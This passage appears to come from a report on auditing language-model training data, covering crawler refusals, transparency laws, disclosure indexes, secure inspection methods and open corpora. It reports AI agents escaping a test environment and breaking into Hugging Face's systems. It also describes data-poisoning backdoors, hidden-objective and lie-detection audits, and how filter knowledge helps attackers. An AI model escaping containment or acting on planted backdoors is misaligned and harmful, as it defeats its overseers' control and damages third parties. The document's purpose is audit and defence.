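An old corpus would be enough to test the added stories, since language models wrote them. But C4's text dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so removing discussion of AI from it would test only the effect of older fiction and commentary. Measuring the influence of what people write about AI today requires recent articles, and reputable news sites are among the sites most likely to refuse crawlers.

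### Planting poisoned documents

Someone who wants to corrupt a model can post poisoned pages where crawlers will find them. The pages might teach the model to write nonsense whenever it sees a certain phrase. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Almost the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

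This makes large corpora harder to audit. Suppose 500 poisoned documents are enough. In a corpus of 10 million documents, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would expect to find five of them. In a corpus of 200 million, a sample of the same size would most likely contain none. Zingg and colleagues argue that even publishing all the data does not protect users from a dishonest developer, because a few poisoned documents are easy to hide. If an auditor did find them, the developer could plausibly blame a stranger for posting them on the web.

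Experiments like these work with any large corpus, because the researchers write the poisoned documents themselves. But finding real attacks requires a corpus that includes the attackers' pages. An archive from last year will not contain pages posted this month, and Common Crawl may contain no pages from a site that refuses CCBot.

### Finding a hidden objective

A developer could also give a model a hidden objective, deliberately or by mistake. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this with an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions and read its answers failed.

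The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so this comparison alone does not show which it needed more. An open corpus might not have adequately replaced the training data, because a developer can create an objective with its own documents, which may not have appeared on the public web.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can make up for a lack of another. They varied the auditor's access to a model's internal calculations, the size of the program that analysed the results, and the amount of data, meaning queries to the model and its responses, not the text it was trained on.

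- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated how much the average predictions of a small classifier differed between two groups of people. With a reasonably large analysis program, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to detect when a developer had secretly swapped a classifier's response for its response to a different input. With only the final prediction, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers improved detection.
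- **Lies.** The auditor judged whether four large language models were lying. Without internal access, 3,000 example conversations gave an average AUC of 0.90. With one internal layer, 100 conversations gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98.

Outputs alone may therefore be enough to measure a difference in treatment, while an auditor who suspects deception has more reason to ask for internal access. But the lie detectors did not transfer well to new types of lie. With full access and the most examples, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the type they were trained on to 0.67 on others, and more examples often made the transfer worse.

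These three audits do not use a training corpus, so the withdrawal of public writing would not affect them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure the value of access to training data, which would help show how much auditors lose when a developer keeps its data secret. They have not yet run the experiment.

### Which safety work needs fresh text

Safety work differs in how recent its training text must be and in whether outsiders can get that text.

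| Text needed | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Fresh public text | Finding newly posted private data or poisoned pages; measuring the effect of current writing about AI; checking filters against new dangerous techniques |
| Any large corpus | Testing filters; adding invented documents; planting poison; studying what a word list removes |
| The developer's own data | Finding out whether a particular closed model trained on illegal images or private records, what its filters removed, or which documents gave it a hidden objective |

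Blocks on crawlers mainly affect the work in the first row. Even for that work, an auditor may need only a modest number of recent pages, if they are the right ones. The developer's secrecy is the obstacle to the work in the last row.

Robots.txt poses little threat to experiments that can use any large corpus, but they do depend on old collections staying available. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both used DCLM, and the second team reused the first team's unfiltered model as its baseline. If DCLM were lost, neither study could be repeated.

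## What developers disclose and what auditors may inspect

Even if every website allowed Common Crawl to collect its pages again, the auditor of a closed model would not know which pages the developer had used. The Dolma 3 team trained on only about a third of the web documents that remained after cleaning, and a commercial developer may be equally selective.

Secrecy may therefore harm audits of leading models more than withdrawal does. The two may also be connected, because developers who fear copyright claims have a reason to hide their sources.

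### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about how they build and release their main models. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

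The 17-point drop probably exaggerates the change. The researchers had revised many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and some important companies did not submit a report. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral.

Ul Islam and Zaman took the index's 24 indicators on pretraining and applied them to the documentation of 41 releases, all of which have public weights. Open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average, and fully open ones met 16.07. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a release counts as fully open only if its developer has shared much of the code and data. The individual requirements are more informative:

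| Information disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Enough to reproduce the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of topics | 0 | 3 |
| Overlap with tests | 0 | 0 |

The last row is equally bad for both groups, but an inadequate report matters more when the data is secret. An auditor can search Olmo 3's published data for test questions without a report from the developer. For an open-weight model with secret data, the developer's report is the only direct evidence, and none of the 27 releases had an adequate one. Some developers publish overlap figures for selected tests, but this was not enough to meet the requirement.

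Newer releases often disclose less than older ones. Ul Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. A lower score does not prove that a developer withdrew anything, because they credited older documentation only if the developer had stated that it still applied.

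Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar result with a different standard. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Does fear of copyright claims cause the secrecy?

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright suits have given developers an incentive to conceal how they build their datasets. In one such suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors accused Anthropic of downloading pirated copies of their books, and the company paid $1.5 billion to settle.

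Meta's Llama models offer some support for this view. The paper on the first Llama, from early 2023, listed its data sources, including Books3, and the share of each. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper as evidence. Llama 2 came out the same month without a list of sources. By Llama 3.1, Meta was again explaining how it cleaned its data, but Ul Islam and Zaman found no equivalent to the first paper's list. A company worried mainly about copyright would behave this way, because a description of its cleaning methods gives an author little to sue over. But Llama 2 appeared so soon after the suit that Meta had probably decided what to disclose before the suit was filed, perhaps expecting such claims.

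Other evidence points to competition. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding details of the data, months before authors first sued the company. Developers have also become more secretive about computing power, where copyright is irrelevant. Ten of the 38 losses of information that Ul Islam and Zaman recorded concerned computing power. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was one of the highest.

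Copyright thus plausibly explains why developers hide the names of their sources, but it is a poor explanation for their secrecy in general. If courts or licences settled the copyright question, some developers might name their sources again, though they would still have a commercial reason to hide how much of each they used.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers also have more sympathetic reasons than fear of lawsuits for withholding their training data, and the strongest is privacy. The audits of LAION-5B and CommonPool found suspected abuse images, passports and credit cards in data from the public web. A developer that published its full corpus could expose the same people again, and some of its data may come from users' private conversations.

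The trade-secret argument is strongest for how developers select and mix data, because they need many experiments to work this out and a rival could copy the result at once. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI says that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This argument is weaker for hiding the use of Common Crawl, which many of xAI's competitors use too.

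Access and disclosure also carry security risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to a model to extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model or get around its safeguards. A list of the websites a developer crawls could also help an attacker decide where to post poisoned pages.

These are good reasons not to put a whole corpus online, but much weaker reasons to refuse a supervised search or to withhold the number of test questions found in the data. Disclosing that number would not reveal personal records or the developer's methods.

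### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets a common minimum. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three sections:

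1. The developer, the model and the types of training data, such as text or images.
2. The sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and machine-written data.
3. The steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major developer.

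Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to which two of those researchers belong, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80. The list also includes 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none. Some of these may not need their own, because one summary can cover several versions of a model.

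The group grades each summary on transparency (how complete and clear the information is) and usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
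| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades depend on the group's reading of the law, and a developer can lose marks just for putting a summary where few people will find it. But the best grades all went to smaller developers, several of which also publish their data or use only licensed material. The developers of the models that auditors most want to examine received much lower grades.

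The Commission has started to enforce the Act. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. A company that keeps ignoring formal requests risks a fine.

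The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent researchers have no such powers under the Act, which gives them the published summary but no right to inspect the material it summarizes.

### California's law and proposals in Congress

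California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources, any copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned the data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave no details of particular datasets. OpenAI's, as Orr describes it, lists categories that nearly every large developer could also list: public internet sources, licensed datasets, machine-written data, and data from users and human labellers.

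xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, contrary to the First. In March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an American policy group, explains that the court found xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

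xAI appealed. In July, California answered that the law covers only commercial speech, meaning factual information that helps customers choose a product, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation took California's side, arguing that transparency laws can break technology companies' control of information about their own systems. The appeal was still pending in late October, and developers must comply in the meantime.

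xAI has since published a summary of Grok 4.5's training data under the EU's rules. That makes it harder to argue that any general summary destroys trade secrets, though California's twelve topics do not match the EU form exactly.

Proposals in Congress would go further, but would mostly benefit rights holders. The TRAIN Act, which a group of senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A researcher looking for leaked test questions could not use such a subpoena unless they owned the copyright to the test. Goyal and colleagues mention other federal proposals that would require audits of the most advanced developers. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January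 2027 will lapse.

### What an auditor can do with a summary

The EU summaries give a rough size for each type of data, the date when collection stopped, and yes-or-no answers about which types of source were used. Kieran Maynard, who has built a dataset from the summaries, found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes for every type: public, licensed and other private data, their own crawlers, user data and machine-written data. An auditor of their models therefore knows that no open corpus can fully substitute for the training data. The developers of Apertus, by contrast, report using only public datasets and no crawler of their own, so an auditor can hope to find all the training data.

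Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model was trained on the chemistry teacher's exercises before being tested on them. The developer's summary lists Common Crawl and a cutoff of January 2026. If the teacher first put the exercises online in March 2026, the model cannot have learned them from that page. If they had been online since 2024, the summary barely helps, because the page might be in some of the many Common Crawl releases since then and missing from others, and most developers that name Common Crawl do not say which releases they used.

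The AI Accountability Lab also found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form has a place for them. Dates can be vague too. Anthropic's summaries give a date up to which "some data" was collected, so other data may have been collected later.

Orr doubts that longer lists of sources would make developers accountable, because the lists would not explain why a developer chose some data and rejected other data. That objection is fair for auditors studying bias, who may need to examine a developer's filters, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. But an auditor checking for leaked test questions needs to search the text itself, which no summary allows, and does not need to know the developer's reasons.

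### Ways to inspect data without publishing it

An auditor can search training data, or verify claims about it, without receiving a copy. The main methods differ in who controls the search and what the auditor can report.

| Method | Who may enter | What leaves | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | The other side's lawyers and experts | Notes, and evidence for the court | A lawsuit | Most findings stay confidential |
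| Secure research room | Approved researchers | Results that staff have checked | Supervision and computing | Whoever runs the room may control the research |
| Remote queries | Nobody | Counts or lists of matches | An index of the data | The auditor has to trust the answers |
| Cryptographic proofs | Nobody | Hashes and proofs | Extra computing, sometimes a great deal | Strong proofs are too slow for large models or require public data |

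### Court review

In a copyright suit, a court can order a developer to show its training data to the people suing it. Authors who sued OpenAI in California agreed with the company on detailed rules for this in September 2024:

1. OpenAI would put the data on a computer without an internet connection, in a secure room at its San Francisco office.
2. The authors' lawyers and experts would show identification, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and computers outside.
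3. They could search the data and take notes, but not copy any of the data into the notes.
4. No part of the data could leave the room without OpenAI's written consent.

In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines (computers simulated on a larger one). The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching them for the newspaper's articles. They also said OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to work out where the articles had gone. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper's side had requested.

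This kind of review has legal force that a voluntary audit lacks, and it lets experts search the actual data. But only someone with a legal claim can use it, and the search is limited to what that claim requires. The *Times*'s experts were looking for the newspaper's articles, not for benchmark questions or private medical records. Confidentiality rules usually prevent experts from using what they see for other research, and a settlement can end a case before the findings become public.

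### Secure research rooms

Statistical offices have long let outsiders study confidential records under supervision. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, trains and approves researchers, reviews their projects and checks their results before release. Under a similar arrangement for training data, a researcher might submit a question and a search program to an independent panel for approval. The developer would then run the program on its full corpus, and staff would check the results for personal details and long quotations before releasing them to the researcher.

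This would suit a contamination audit well. The researcher would need only a list of question numbers and the share of each question that appeared in the corpus, which would reveal almost none of the training text. Tracing a model's answer to its source would be harder, because the result would be the passage itself or its web address.

A developer that chooses which researchers may inspect its training data can admit only friendly ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want data from the largest online platforms apply to a national regulator, and the platform must provide the data if the regulator approves. The Act addresses risks on platforms and does not open AI developers' training corpora, but the same arrangement for those corpora would take that choice away from developers.

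A recent investigation at OpenAI had much narrower terms. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

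This investigation concerned an incident, but an auditor of training data could face the same terms. Each restriction may be justified, for example to prevent access to a dangerous model, but together they let the company under investigation limit the questions, the evidence and the published answer. California's law on serious AI incidents, SB 53, also did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow.

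Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could accept less access to a model in return for more queries or computing power, though in their own experiments this worked for only some audits.

### Queries without releasing the data

A developer could also answer auditors' questions about its training data without sharing the data. An auditor would send 1,000 test questions, and the developer's software would return the number of training documents that contain at least one of them. OLMoTrace already searches trillions of words in seconds, so the tools for this exist.

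Even a count can reveal something private. If an auditor asks how many documents mention a certain person and a certain illness, an answer of one may be enough to expose a diagnosis. The usual protection is to add a small random error to each count. With a standard kind of random error, called Laplace noise, the chance that the error is larger than t is:

```
chance of an error larger than t = e^(-t/b)
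```

Here b sets the size of the noise. If b is 2, the error is larger than 6 only about 5% of the time, so a true count of 80 documents would usually come back as between 74 and 86, which is accurate enough to show that a test has leaked. But a columnist who asks whether a particular column is in the data needs to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, and the noise is too large for that. An auditor could average the noise away by repeating the question, so the developer would also have to limit the number of queries.

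To correct a model's score, the auditor must know which questions leaked, not just how many. The developer could instead score the model internally on leaked and clean questions separately and release only the two scores. In either case, the auditor has to send the test to the developer and trust that the software searched the real training data and not an edited copy.

### Cryptographic proofs

Hashes can reduce the need for trust. Before training, a developer calculates a hash of each document, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one remains. It publishes this final hash, called the root. Reaching the root takes about 30 rounds of pairing for a billion documents.

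If an auditor later asks about a particular article, the developer can prove it is in the dataset by supplying about 30 of the intermediate hashes. The auditor combines them with the article's hash and checks that the result matches the root. The proof is less than a kilobyte and reveals no other document. If the developer has sorted the documents by hash, it can also prove that an article is absent by showing that the hashes that would come just before and after it are next to each other.

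Such proofs work only for exact copies and, like any list of hashes, cannot show that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

Auditors normally can't confirm a developer's account of training by repeating it, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and different chips do them in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier ways of verifying training gave only probable answers and could miss a backdoor that someone had planted with a few documents.

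Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can check the training exactly. They fixed the order of every sum, random number and document, so that different types of hardware produce identical results. Gensyn published the data, the code, a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, and hashes of the model's state. An auditor can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. No single computer could repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so the plan is for many auditors to share its 80,957 steps.

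Auditors who check the training run by repeating its steps need to repeat nearly all of them. If a dishonest developer had secretly changed the data at one step, an auditor who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of noticing. If the developer had changed 100 steps, the chance would be about 63%. Each step in the main part of the run processed about 4.7 million tokens, enough to include hundreds of planted documents.

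This certainty makes training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their method is about five times slower than ordinary training, but that estimate excludes the time spent calculating hashes. With hashing, as in the actual run, it processed 169,400 tokens a second on six servers, while ordinary software processed 1,136,000, nearly seven times as many. Partly for this reason, they trained their model on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and their model does worse than OLMo on benchmarks.

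The method also requires the developer to publish its data, so it does not help with closed models whose developers cite privacy or trade secrets. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could help with these models, because they let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as Gensyn's run would take more than two years, even though Kaizen's network was about 160 times smaller than Gensyn's.

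## Open corpora built with permission, and exemptions for research

Inspecting a closed model's training data requires a court order or the developer's cooperation. Researchers need neither when the data is already public. Rights holders demanded the removal of Books3, but they have little reason to do the same to a corpus of work that anyone may reuse. Where owners refuse commercial training, a legal exemption for research, or a signal that distinguishes research from commercial training, could still let researchers copy their work.

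### Corpora of public-domain and openly licensed work

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a 7.6-terabyte corpus they assembled from 30 sources. Some of the text is in the public domain, either because its copyright has expired or because it never had any, as with documents that American federal employees write at work. The rest has an open licence, which lets anyone copy, change and share it for any purpose. For example, the team accepted the Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, but rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

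The corpus includes American patents going back to 1782, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, research papers, code from The Stack v2 and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Many of its old books come from a collection released by the Library of Congress and from others that the Internet Archive scanned for members of HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries. American copyright on books of this age lasts 95 years, so the team, working in late 2024, included only those published before 1929. These collections contain a lot of edited prose, but they can't help an auditor check whether a model memorised a recent novel.

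Licence labels can be wrong, because anyone can upload someone else's work and attach an open licence to it, a practice known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues therefore rejected some sources, including a ready-made collection of YouTube transcripts, and chose over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices. Many matches were wrong, since a page may carry such a notice for one photograph while its owner reserves all rights in the text. The team inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered all their content.

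They also compared the Common Pile with three similar corpora:

| Corpus | Size | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | Mostly English, from 30 sources |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | More languages and much less English; no full licence record for some documents |
| KL3M | 3 TB | Almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | 12 sources, one of which has no open licence |

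This is a rival team's view of Common Corpus, but the point about licence records matters to auditors. A host that knows the origin and licence of each document can delete only the ones that turn out to be pirated. A host without such records may have to withdraw everything from the same source, much as RedPajama lost its Project Gutenberg books along with Books3.

The Common Pile contains enough openly licensed text to train a usable model. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models called Comma on it, each with 7 billion parameters, and found them comparable to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training budget. The Llama models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on openly licensed text can compete with today's best.

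An open licence is also weaker than consent to AI training. A lecturer who shared her notes in 2012 was probably not thinking of chatbots, and the team concedes that many owners never considered this use. The Common Pile also contains little recent news, because few news sites use open licences. It is therefore a poor stand-in for a closed developer's corpus, but Comma could serve as a reference model in membership inference because it was almost certainly not trained on modern novels, apart from quotations. The comparison would be rough, since a model trained on so many patents and court decisions may predict any novel poorly.

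### What respecting opt-outs costs a model

A less strict way to build a corpus is to start from the whole web and leave out the sites that refuse AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much this harms a model. They took FineWeb-Edu and removed every page that its site's robots.txt file blocked for any AI crawler on their list in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had copied the page years before the refusal. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and an identical one on the reduced corpus.

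The model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. The team also trained a third model without text from 1,158 news publishers, to see what would happen if the whole news industry refused. This removed about another 4% of the text, and the model averaged 42.6%.

These averages are weak evidence that leaving out the refused pages does no harm. The model trained without them scored 5.3 percentage points higher on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and there is no obvious reason why losing text would help with that. Without Winogrande, that model averages 41.1% and the one trained on everything averages 41.4%. Some tests were also too hard for models this small. On CommonsenseQA, both scored about 20%, which is what guessing among its five possible answers would give, so the test could not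 have shown a loss.

Fan and colleagues did find losses in particular areas. The model trained without the refused pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on statements altered to mislead. In a second experiment, they took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and continued its training with refused pages on one subject added. Medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. News pages made no consistent difference. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical pages hardly helped either, so refusals may hurt a well-trained model more than a small experimental one.

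Copies on other sites probably explain why the overall loss was so small. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from *The New York Times*. After the team removed the sites that had refused, including the newspaper's own, the figure was still 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. An auditor who searches an open corpus for an article's text may therefore find a copy at another address, even if a search for the original website finds nothing.

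Withdrawing a page can still harm an audit more than it harms a model's training. A model trained without a newspaper's report of a flood can learn the same facts from a blog, but an auditor tracing the source of a sentence from a closed model needs the page that contains it.

### How Apertus applies opt-outs

Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, follows the same rule on a much larger scale. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. In January 2025 they fetched the robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and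 4% of the non-English text. If they could not retrieve a robots.txt file, perhaps because the site had gone offline, they treated the text as permitted.

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text and gives April 2026 as the latest date of collection. But the developers reused the January 2025 list of refusals, so a site that began to refuse OpenAI in 2026 but still allowed Common Crawl could be in the data. They also answered yes to the form's questions about crawlers and machine-written data, so ready-made public datasets may not account for everything in version 1.5.

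Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Opt-outs may have contributed to these weaknesses, but the model also differs from its rivals in its languages, budget and training methods. Separating these causes would require a comparison like Fan and colleagues', with two versions of Apertus.

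### Fully open models as test subjects

Auditors can use fully open models to test their own methods, because they can look up the right answer in the training data. Zingg and colleagues count about a dozen model families as fully transparent, though some of those developers hold back a small part of the data. Four of the open models suit different kinds of work:

| Model | Largest version | Particular use to auditors |
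|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion parameters | Tracing answers to a published corpus |
| Marin | 32 billion | Following decisions during development |
| Apertus | 70 billion | Testing detection methods on planted texts |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | Repeating exact training steps |

Marin, which began at Stanford University, publicly records its experiments, including failed ones, on GitHub. An auditor can see which data mixtures its developers tried and why they chose one, which couldn't be learned from the finished corpus alone.

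Apertus's developers inserted test material into its training data, including passages from Project Gutenberg, repeated between 1 and 128 times each, and a small number of poisoned examples. Researchers can check a detection method against the published list of these texts and count its mistakes.

The planted passages also showed a weakness in extraction tests. The developers trained the model with Goldfish loss, a technique that skips about one token in fifty when the model learns to predict the next token, which leaves gaps in its memory of any long passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented word-for-word recitation, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. A closed developer could use the same technique, and an auditor who asked its model to recite a novel might then wrongly conclude that the novel was not in the training data.

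OPEN-1B, Gensyn's repeatable model, also allows unusually exact experiments on influence. Suppose the model processed a newspaper article at step 41,250. An auditor can measure how well the saved copies from steps 41,200 and 41,300 predict the article, then repeat the 100 steps between them without the article. Judging by the speed of the original run, this would take about a day and a half on one of the 48 processors Gensyn used. OPEN-1B would also suit MAGIC, the attribution method that needs every training text in its original order.

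OPEN-1B has drawbacks as a test subject. Donaghy and colleagues report that it averaged 50.1 on ten standard tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. It scored 25.9% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, which is barely above guessing, so auditors can't learn much from it about how leaked answers inflate scores on difficult exams. Reproducing the model exactly also depends on a software library that Gensyn describes as proprietary.

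The owners of most of its training text did not give permission either. About 80% of the text comes from two web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the rest is code, mathematics and scientific writing. Donaghy and colleagues call their sources permissively licensed, but Kandpal and colleagues warn that the licence on a web corpus such as FineWeb covers only the collection, and that authors keep the copyright in their individual pages. A publisher could still demand the removal of its articles, and nobody could then repeat the steps that used them.

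### How far the findings carry over to closed models

Findings from open corpora apply best to closed models when they concern methods. For example, a search for matching runs of 13 words misses a translated test question regardless of the model's size. Findings about one model's training data hardly apply to other models, since the presence of a test in Dolma 3 does not show that OpenAI trained on it.

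Findings about how much a model memorises its training data are harder to transfer, because memorisation depends on the model's size. Fan and colleagues gave models the beginnings of articles from *The New York Times* and had them choose the true continuation from several options. Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose correctly 42.8% of the time with 0.5 billion parameters and 63.8% with 7 billion. The average length of the longest passage reproduced word for word also grew by more than half. Larger models generally predict continuations better, but the longer matches suggest that they also memorise more. An auditor who estimated memorisation from OPEN-1B would probably underestimate it for a leading commercial model.

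Closed developers also use data that open ones can't publish, such as licensed newspapers and users' conversations. No experiment on Olmo 3 can show how a model behaves after training on millions of private chats. Researchers can partly check whether a result applies to closed models by repeating the experiment on open models of several sizes and with several mixtures of data. If the result stays the same, as with the number of documents needed to poison a model, it is more likely to apply to closed models too.

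Machine-written training text complicates audits even of open models. Zingg and colleagues point out that much of the mathematics and coding material used to train Nvidia's Nemotron models came from other language models, and that another model helped to score the answers used in the last stage of training Apertus. They cite evidence that a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training text. An auditor might trace an odd political opinion to a machine-written document but be unable to trace it further, because the developer of the model that wrote the document keeps that model's training data secret.

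### Does full openness help attackers?

Zingg and colleagues argue that openness can currently help attackers more than defenders. People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards and develop attacks that sometimes work on closed models too. Public training data reveals which languages had enough text for the model to answer a question but perhaps too little for it to recognise a harmful one. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned pages that pass the filter. When researchers find a flaw, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

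Publishing the data also exposes the people in it. Apertus's developers used software to replace e-mail addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers in its web text. They did not use it on code and mathematics, where it raised too many false alarms. Such software looks for fixed patterns, so it misses names and medical histories, which do not follow one.

Much of the danger from attackers, however, comes from the weights, and an auditor looking for leaked tests or abuse images needs only the data. A developer could publish the data and keep the weights private, although Zingg and colleagues found no notable model released this way. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the data, since researchers have extracted training text from closed models. Research on open models has also uncovered many of the weaknesses that developers now try to fix in closed ones.

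The case for publishing a corpus is much weaker for personal data than for patents, code and encyclopaedias. Anyone can search a published corpus for a neighbour's name, while extracting text from a closed model takes skill and yields fragments. For medical records or private messages, supervised search is a better compromise than publication.

### Copyright exceptions for research

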